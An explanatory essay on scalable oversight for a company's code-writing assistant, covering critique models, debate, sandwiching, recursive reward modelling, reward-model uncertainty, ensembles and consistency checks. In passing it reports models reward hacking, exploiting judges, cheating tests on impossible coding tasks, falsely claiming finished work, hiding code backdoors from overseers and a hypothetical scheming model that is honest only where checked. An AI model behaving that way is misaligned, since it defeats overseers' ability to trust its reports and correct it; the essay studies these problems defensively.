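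Those percentages come from an early experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others honestly, and people wrote the rest with a flaw hidden on purpose. Labellers wrote down every fault they could find, either alone or after seeing eight criticisms from the model. Six labellers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary type and whether the labeller saw the criticisms.

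With AI help, labellers found about 50% more faults. They found the deliberately hidden flaw 45% of the time, up from 27% without help (each with a standard error of about 5 percentage points). The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the labellers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. Most of the extra faults were minor, though labellers also found more of the serious ones.

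Assisted labellers still missed over half of the hidden flaws. If the company's reviewers caught failures at the same rate, they would need about 670 clean audits, instead of 1,100, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of changes fail. Saunders and colleagues also caution that summaries aren't hard to judge. The labellers needed ten minutes at most, so the experiment shows that a model can help careless or hurried people with a manageable task, but not that it can help people with a task beyond their ability.

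Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved closer to the company's problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by training models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

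### Does the model mention every flaw it can detect?

An assistant may be able to tell that an answer is bad but be unable or unwilling to point out the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this with the discriminator-critique gap, where a discriminator is a model trained to predict whether an answer contains a flaw. In their experiments, the same language model wrote the answers, scored them as a discriminator and criticised them.

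The model writes two answers to each question, and the researchers choose between them in two ways. They can take the answer that the discriminator scores higher. Or they can ask the model to criticise both answers, have a person judge whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and take the answer with the less serious flaw. If $Q$ is the average quality of the chosen answers, then

$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{discriminator}} - Q_{\text{critique}}.$$

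A large positive gap would mean the model can detect flaws it doesn't describe. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and one kind of logic puzzle, and a negative gap for addition and reading comprehension. The gap can be negative because a person filters out the bad criticisms but doesn't check the discriminator's judgments. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models.

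Leike called the gap surprisingly small and wrote that his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of the problem, even on a code dataset made for the purpose. He took this as a sign that models are fairly good at describing the flaws in their work to people, but he worried that the gap didn't shrink as models got larger.

A small gap shows that the criticisms convey most of what the discriminator has learned to detect, but the discriminator may itself miss some flaws. Suppose the company's reviewers have never marked distant faults, so the discriminator has learned to ignore them. The critic, trained on the same reviewers' comments, doesn't mention them either. Both methods then choose the same wrong answers, so the gap is zero. Planted faults would help here too, because they provide correct labels for a kind of flaw that reviewers miss. A discriminator trained on those labels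 could reveal what the critic leaves out.

A large gap doesn't always indicate concealment either. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might rate an answer as flawed because its style matches that of a person whose answers tend to be flawed, without having detected any flaw it could describe.

### Debate

A critic that works for the reviewer might miss a fault or withhold it. In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the judge can correctly answer questions that would be too hard without the debate.

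Debate helps some judges but not others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments for human judges who weren't experts. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

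The judges still got more than four in ten questions wrong. Pooling several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges hadn't seen debated, but the improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

AI judges benefited from debate less consistently than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people and a single adviser didn't. In that experiment, AI judges playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for humans. These results are compatible because an AI judge can be more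 accurate than a person and still benefit less from debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to label a stronger model's answers for training. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Tests or answer keys supplied the ground truth. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

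Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, where it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Approving wrong solutions is the more harmful mistake in training because the policy learns to produce more of them. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

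Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The company could therefore try a single independent criticism before running a full debate. It would first need to find out whether the critic spots faults that its reviewers miss and whether the reviewers then check the critic's claims, which it can do by planting faults in the outputs.

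Training the debaters to win causes overoptimisation again, this time against the judge instead of the reward model. Carro and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, training with debate led to less exploitation than training on an AI grader's scores.

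A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the error, even knowing that the conclusion is false. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The standard example is the claim that some very large number is prime. A quick statistical test may show that it isn't, but the natural way to refute the claim in a debate is to name a divisor, which can be extremely hard to find. Leike answers that recursive reward modelling could easily handle this example, because people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. He concedes that this may not be true of other tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems. The company would have to show that judging a code change belongs to that class, and it might not, because a fault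 can depend on one deleted line 8,000 lines away.

### How help fares as the capability gap grows

Assistance has to keep working as the models under review get stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this with four games in which one model tries to deceive another. In one game, the attacker hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer tries to find it. The others are a debate, a social deduction game called Mafia, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

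The researchers measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to skill at each game, then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. They allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and assumed that every step had to succeed.

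| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate was barely better than a coin toss, which would give the judge the right answer half the time. Debate appears to do best, but random play almost never wins the other games. Success fell further as the gap widened.

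The figures are rough, because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from single games and never ran the chains of overseers. They also prompted models to be deceptive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently. The backdoor game may be too easy for the overseers, because each backdoor sat in one short program and people could often see it. Real attacks can be spread over several files, as the company's distant faults are. On the other hand, the overseers had none of the tools or human help that a company would provide. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that an assistant that works well today will still be good enough for a much stronger policy.

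### Sandwiching

Planted flaws test whether reviewers find faults that somebody has thought of, while sandwiching tests their overall judgement. Researchers choose a task that experts can judge but the participants can't, let the participants use AI help, and reveal the experts' verdicts only at the end. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. Elasky and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra.

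The company could have engineers review 40 long changes in full, at a cost of $100,000, and then have junior developers judge the same changes with and without an assistant, spending two hours on each. If the juniors agreed with the engineers much more often when they had the assistant, the company would have direct evidence that the assistant helps them judge changes of the length it cares about. The company could also reuse the engineers' 40 verdicts to compare assistants, although it would eventually tune the assistant to those particular changes.

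The experts' verdicts count as ground truth, so the test can't detect faults that the experts miss. It also can't cover tasks that no expert can judge, which are the ones developers will eventually need help with. In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh proposes a partial workaround. Some fields may be as hard as the one a developer cares about but easier to check, perhaps because people have worked on them for longer. The post's example is designing secure cryptographic protocols, which might be as difficult as AI safety research. Developers could train and test their methods in such a field and hope that the results transfer to a different subject of similar difficulty. Ansh expects this transfer to be easier than transfer from easy tasks to hard ones, but says it is far from guaranteed.

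Models could probably tell the two fields apart, as Ansh notes. A model plotting against its developers could help honestly in the field where experts check the answers and dishonestly in the other.

### Who checks the assistant?

One objection is that assistance only moves the problem from the reward model to the assistant. The company trusts A2's list of dependencies in a 20,000-line change, but people trained A2 on smaller cases. If nobody checks its lists for long changes, the company is relying on A2 to generalise, much as it relied on the reward model before.

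Leike argues that people should be able to trace any verdict back to human judgements. They would evaluate each assistance task separately, then use that assistance to evaluate the task it supports. He would let models generalise between these tasks so that fewer labels are needed, as long as people can still use this process to reach the ground truth when they want to measure a model's performance.

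How much this costs depends on how many of the assistants' answers each verdict needs. Suppose a review relies on 200 answers from A1 and A2, each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong answer spoils the verdict. The chance that all 200 are right is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Raising it to 95% requires an error rate below about 0.026%, and by the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 11,700 checks without an error. At six minutes per check, that is 1,170 hours, or $117,000. This is the price of 47 full reviews, but the company can pay it once for each version of the assistants, so the regress can be affordable when the answers are quick to check.

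But some answers are hard to check. If A2 reports that another file repeats the password check, the reviewer can open the file and look. To confirm a report that nothing else relies on the check, though, the reviewer has to search the whole program, which is the 25-hour job that the assistant was meant to replace. The company therefore has to rely on generalisation again, mainly when the assistant reports that it found nothing. It can learn how often such reports are wrong by planting faults and occasionally doing a full review, so it still needs some of the expensive audits.

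The company could also require evidence for these answers. Leike argues that when a model writes code based on an "intuition" it can't support, the evaluation assistant should point out the missing evidence and people should then discard the code, even if it might have worked. Similarly, the company could accept only changes that keep every password check in one module, and use a program to enforce the rule. Reviewers would then have a claim they can check instead of an assurance that nothing is wrong. The company would lose some good changes. Leike writes that such losses could be substantial, but that it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

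### Does it only have to reach alignment research?

Leike argues that recursive reward modelling only has to scale far enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research done by AI. He doesn't expect it to keep working indefinitely as tasks get harder, but the AI systems doing this research could help solve the remaining problems, starting with how to make their successors more aligned than they are. These systems could be narrower than a general-purpose agent and work without internet access, and people could discard any result they couldn't evaluate rigorously. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

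In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute dispute that this stopping point is safe. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate. They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't plotting anything. They worry that the research will contain systematic errors that neither people nor models notice, and that a developer will release a dangerous system because the evidence for its safety looks convincing.

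The research must produce an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate depends on judgements that have no clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong. One is how much a test can reveal about real behaviour, since nobody can safely give a model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Another is how to combine many results that share the same assumptions.

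Shared assumptions can make the combined evidence from several papers much weaker. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, then sees ten reassuring papers, each with a result twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results would look reassuring whether the model was safe or scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even if nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers.

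Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be worse. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Models can produce far more work than anyone can read carefully, and people may be unable to understand some of their arguments. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an overoptimistic safety estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

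Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of AI assistance solve the problem of evaluating hard outputs. Splitting a judgement into parts helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but experts will still disagree about some of them. Debate and recursive reward modelling also lack a good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are linked.

This argument is a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught those failures, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Leike's evidence is also inconclusive. Agreement between NeurIPS committees shows that reviewers respond to something in the papers, but they could agree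 because they share the same mistaken ideas about what makes a paper good.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could measure the problem. In one kind, non-experts would use AI help to judge research and experts would grade their judgments, as in sandwiching. A second kind would give models research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended, so the answers are known but the models can't have read them. In a third, a team would try to hide errors in a collection of papers while AI-assisted reviewers searched for them.

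Leike's proposal is strongest for the parts of alignment research that a procedure can verify. He gives the example of a theorem-proving AI system, whose proofs a simple program can check line by line. But people would still have to decide whether a theorem's assumptions are true of the system they want to release, which a proof checker can't verify.

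## Can warning signals replace checking the outputs?

Audits and AI-assisted reviews both take engineers' time. Warning signals take much less, because a developer can compute them from the outputs and the reward model without anyone having to judge the outputs. The company could compute several of them for all 2,000 long changes its assistant writes in a year.

The company could use a signal to choose which changes its engineers review, while still auditing others at random. This works if flagged changes contain faults more often than the rest, and a poor signal only wastes some reviews. The company could also skip reviews whenever a signal looks normal. A poor signal would then let faults through, so the company would need to know that the signal still predicts errors on long changes. Verdicts on short changes can't establish that, for the same reason that they can't establish whether the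 reward model is accurate on long ones.

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest signal is the reward model's confidence, which is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the answer it prefers. Confidence is calibrated if the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort comparisons into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

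$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons fall into group $m$.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how the calibration of a reward model that judges English summaries changes under distribution shift. To create the shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

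| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the model was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that translating the summaries lowered its average confidence only from about 87% to 86%, while its accuracy fell by nearly seven percentage points. Someone monitoring only its confidence would have seen little sign of the drop in accuracy.

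LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted random words to control the size of the shift. As they scrambled more of the summaries, accuracy fell before confidence did. On badly scrambled text, the model's confidence was low and it was often wrong, so its calibration was excellent, although the original labels may no longer apply to such text. Confidence was least reliable on summaries that were only somewhat unfamiliar. A 20,000-line change consists of ordinary-looking code, so the company should probably expect the same overconfidence there.

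Other signals try to measure unfamiliarity directly. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, a detector from image classification, to a pair of answers with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$:

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\big).$$

The detector is supposed to give higher values to pairs that are less like the training data. It gave a translated pair a higher value than an English one 63% of the time when only the prompt was translated, 73% when only the summaries were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector still misclassified 60% to 72% of the other.

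The formula has a further weakness when a policy trains against the reward model. Two login fixes that score 2.0 and 0.5 have an energy of −2.2. If the assistant learns to write fixes that score 6.0 and 5.0, the energy falls to −6.3, so the detector rates them as more familiar, even if the higher scores come from a loophole. Overoptimisation would therefore tend to suppress the warning.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also be of little use for the long changes, because the company already knows they are unlike its training data. Flagging all 2,000 wouldn't help it choose which to review. The detector would be more useful for shifts nobody has noticed, such as customers starting to request code for medical devices.

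### What newer uncertainty methods add

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, tested four methods that give each answer a range of plausible rewards instead of a single number. A judgement that one answer is better counts as confident if the two ranges don't overlap. No method was best across all model sizes and training datasets. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling often made more difference than the choice of method. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They scored fixed pairs of answers and did not train a policy against any of the reward models.

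*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) supports using uncertainty estimates to sort reward models' verdicts. Reward models predicted better on the half of the examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty than on randomly chosen ones. Existing methods of estimating uncertainty performed inconsistently across datasets and measures, but the method proposed in the paper did best throughout.

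One of the four methods in *RewardUQ* is simple enough to try on the company's problem. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers $z$ that represent an answer inside the model, and estimates the uncertainty as

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}.$$

The matrix $H$ adds up the squared differences between chosen and rejected answers in training, plus a small constant. The uncertainty is therefore higher in directions where the training pairs differed less often. For the gap between two answers, $z$ is the difference between their representations.

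Suppose the representation consists of two counts, local faults and distant faults. If each of the 10,000 short pairs differs by two local faults and no distant ones, and the constant is 1, then $H$ is 40,001 for local faults and 1 for distant faults. Long 1 and Long 2, the two changes in the earlier example, differ by three local faults and eight distant ones. The uncertainty is $\sqrt{9/40{,}001+64/1}\approx8$, far more than the three-point gap between them under the local rule, so the company gets a clear warning.

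If the representation leaves out distant faults, the uncertainty is only 0.015. The method works only if the model represents the feature that has changed, even though its training never showed how that feature should affect the score. Pretraining may supply such a representation, but the uncertainty estimate can't show whether it has.

### Five reward models that agree

Developers can also train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. The assumption is that different models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. One takes their mean $\bar r$. The other two are more cautious:

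$$R_{\text{lowest}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models protects the policy from an error as long as at least one model doesn't make it. The penalised score falls when the models disagree.

The company can try both ensembles on two long changes. Long 1 has three local faults and nine distant ones. Long 2, the better change, has six local faults and one distant one. In ensemble A, the five members subtract 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each local fault, and all ignore distant faults. In ensemble B, every member subtracts one point for each local fault, but the five subtract 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points for each distant fault. All ten models rank every pair of short changes the same way.

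| Combined score | A: Long 1 | A: Long 2 | B: Long 1 | B: Long 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.0 | −6.0 | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| Lowest | −3.3 | −6.6 | −10.2 | −6.8 |
| Penalised ($\lambda=0.5$) | −3.02 | −6.09 | −8.94 | −6.34 |

In ensemble B, three of the five members score Long 1, the worse change, above Long 2. Long 1 also has the higher mean score, but Long 2 is higher on both cautious scores. In ensemble A, all five members score Long 1 higher, each with about 95% confidence, and no way of combining their scores corrects the error. Their scores also vary less on Long 1 than on Long 2, which makes the worse change look safer.

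The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used an ensemble similar to ensemble B. Its five members trained on the same comparisons, a quarter of them mislabelled, and differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the mean score led to overoptimisation, but using the cautious scores did not. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation with the cautious scores also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. However, the true scores came from a larger reward model. The mislabelling was also random, so the members had little reason to learn the same mistake from it.

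In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found more errors that all members of an ensemble shared. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But on summaries and chatbot answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

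Ensembles were most robust when their members were pretrained separately. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the summaries such an ensemble chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. This suggests that retraining one base model with new seeds, which takes less compute, leaves out much of the useful variety.

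Policies could exploit even the better ensembles. On the chatbot task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the members didn't disagree enough to give a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found the habits by examining the outputs. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but further away the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

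### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate these two kinds of error mathematically. Write the error of model $j$ as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all $J$ models share and $u_j$ is its own independent error. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

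The shared error appears only in the equation for the mean, so it doesn't affect how much the models disagree. If five models have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.25, their disagreement is 0.2 and the error variance of their mean is 1.05. If they have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their mean is 0.2. The models in the second case disagree four times as much, but their mean is far more accurate.

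Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal the shared error. In ensemble A, the average score for Long 1 is −3. Its true quality could be −3 with no shared error, or −12 with a shared error of nine points, and the five scores would be the same either way. Outside evidence can in principle distinguish these cases, and they derive a guarantee from two independent measures of quality. On school mathematics problems with known answers, 80 pairs of solutions gave a valid but useless bound, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

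Using models from different companies might seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

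independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and any number of similar judges would be worth at most 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each developer made the figure slightly worse, at 1.9.

Kohli's results show that agreement among judges can help identify the more reliable verdicts but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When any of them disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer who checked only the 681 disputed questions would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the other 29, which were among the 319 unanimous verdicts. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

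When Kohli asked the judges to think step by step, their correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. This was one prompt on one task, and it doesn't show how well a grader's written reasoning reflects its uncertainty. But it is a reason not to treat nine similar explanations as nine independent pieces of evidence.

Even the correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. Now suppose that either exactly one judge is wrong or all three are, with the four possible combinations equally likely. The errors of any two judges are still independent of each other, but all three are wrong one time in four.

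*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such an excess in practice. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and Chen's 90% interval for the excess runs from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

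Ensemble disagreement isn't always a good way to choose what to label, even though it only has to correlate with error to be useful for that. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the ensemble's members shared one pretrained model.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

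Some methods turn these signals into an estimate of accuracy in the new setting. One of them, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled data from the old setting. If the company's reward model gets 720 of 1,000 short pairs right, the company finds the confidence level that exactly 720 of the 1,000 pairs exceed, say 65%. It then counts how many unlabelled long pairs exceed the same level. If 60% do, the estimated accuracy on long pairs is 60%.

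The estimate is correct only if the share of pairs above the threshold keeps matching the share that the model gets right. The local rule breaks this match on long changes. They contain more faults of every kind, so their scores tend to lie further apart, which raises the rule's confidence. The company might find that 85% of long pairs exceed the threshold and conclude that its reward model works better on long changes, when it actually works much worse on them because it misses distant faults.

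Agreement-on-the-line uses several models instead of one model's confidence. The company would train a varied set of reward models and measure how often each pair of models agrees on short changes and on long ones, which takes no labels. Suppose two models that agree on 80% of short comparisons agree on 74% of long ones, and two that agree on 90% of short comparisons agree on 82% of long ones. A straight line through these points is

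$$\text{long}=0.8\times\text{short}+10.$$

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. A reward model with 72% accuracy on short changes should then have about 68% on long ones. (In practice researchers usually rescale the percentages first, to make the points fall closer to a line.)

Ensemble A shows how this can fail, because its members agree completely at both lengths and so give no sign of any loss of accuracy. Adding more varied models would help only if some had learned to notice distant faults. A good fit on other shifts, such as Python to Rust, would be evidence for using the line there, but the company would still need verdicts on long changes to know whether accuracy on them follows the line.

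Disagreement between two reward models puts a lower bound on their average error rate without any such assumption. When they prefer different changes, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of long pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.44, as Kohli found between judges on preference comparisons. They then disagree on about 18% of pairs, so the company can be sure that the average error rate is at least 9%. If it assumed that the errors were independent, it would estimate a rate of 10%, half the true figure. The company therefore can't use low disagreement on unlabelled data to rule out a high error rate, although high disagreement would prove one.

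### Looking inside the reward model

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it affects the output, could help by showing why a reward model gave a particular score. An engineer who can't judge a long code change may still be able to judge the reason for its score. If the reward model gives a change four extra points because it contains a lot of copied code, the engineer can reject that reason without reading all 20,000 lines.

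A conventional reward model makes part of this calculation easy, because its last step is a weighted sum, $r=\theta^{\top}z$. Suppose the company averages the internal activity on changes with copied code, subtracts the average on similar changes without it, and scales the result to a direction $v$ of length one. The part of the score that lies along this direction is

$$(\theta^{\top}v)\,(v^{\top}z).$$

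Suppose $\theta^{\top}v$ is 0.8. In a short change with $v^{\top}z=0.5$, copied code adds 0.4 points, which could be a reasonable preference for small, safe edits. In a long change with $v^{\top}z=6$, it adds 4.8 points. The company can then tell that its reward model probably overrates the long change, even though nobody has judged the change itself.

This inference depends on $v$ representing the same thing in long changes as in the short ones used to find it. The direction might also represent something that often accompanies copied code, such as repetitive formatting. To test this, the company can add copied code to a long change and check whether $v^{\top}z$ rises. It can also change only the formatting and check that $v^{\top}z$ doesn't rise.

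It is harder to find something the reward model doesn't account for. If engineers search its internal activity for distant faults and find no sign of them, the model may not represent such faults, or the search may have failed. It is simpler to plant a distant fault and check whether the score changes, and this gives a clearer answer for that kind of fault. Interpretability would help most by revealing a reason for a high score that nobody had thought to test, but the company would still need to know how much of the score the identified reasons explained.

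### Consistency checks and consistent mistakes

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike lists seven consistency checks, including interpretability, that developers could use to catch a model lying. They are applied here to the local rule, which ignores distant faults.

| Check | What should match for a code change | Does the local rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | The score of the whole and the scores of its pieces | Yes |
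| Explanations and critiques | The score and the model's stated reasons | Yes, if it lists only local faults |
| Cross-examination | Answers to the same question asked in different ways | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong copies | Verdicts from copies trained on human labels | Yes, if the copies learn the same rule |
| Interpretability | The score and what developers know of the model's workings | No, if they can see that it ignores distant faults |
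| Logic and probability | Verdicts that don't contradict one another | Yes |
| Written principles | The score and the model's own reading of its guidelines | Yes, if that reading omits distant faults |

The thorough rule does worse on the decomposition check. It gives Long 1 a score of −12, but its scores for the pieces add up to −3, because no single piece contains a distant fault. A company that trusted this check would reject the thorough rule, which is correct, and keep the local one.

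Some checks also can't fail for certain kinds of scorer. For example, a reward model that gives each answer one number can never prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so testing it for such cycles reveals nothing. The test is informative for a grader that compares two answers in one prompt, because that grader can contradict itself. In Kohli's preference test, all nine judges showed some tendency to pick whichever answer came first, even though the prompt warned against it.

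Leike concedes that a model could pass every check and be an "incredibly consistent liar", but argues that each added check raises the capability a model needs to keep its lies consistent. Developers then only need enough checks that their best models can't do this. The argument is reasonable for deliberate lies, because a liar has to keep track of a false story, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes. A model needs less capability to follow the local rule than the thorough one, and the local rule's simplicity makes its results consistent.

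Leike proposes checking models trained on AI-assisted judgements against models trained by weak-to-strong generalisation. This is more promising than retraining with new random seeds because the two methods have different weaknesses. But they can share errors if both rely on the same reviewers' labels or the same pretrained model. With the 20% error rate used above, independent methods would be wrong on about 6% of the verdicts they agree on. If their errors had a correlation of 0.44, that would rise to 13%, and they would also agree more often, which would make the result look better.

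The company can test how well the signals predict failures by computing them for the changes it already audits. Suppose all the signals look normal for 200 of the 283 randomly audited changes, and engineers find no failures among those 200. By the rule of three, the failure rate among changes with normal signals is below about 1.5%. The company could then review every flagged change, about 500 more, and skip the rest. That would take about 790 reviews and cost about $2 million, compared with $5 million for reviewing everything, but up to about 18 failures could still get through. The estimate comes from audits of the current assistant, so it no longer applies once the company retrains it. It would go out of date fastest if the company used the same signals as part of the reward, because the assistant would then learn to write changes that keep them normal.
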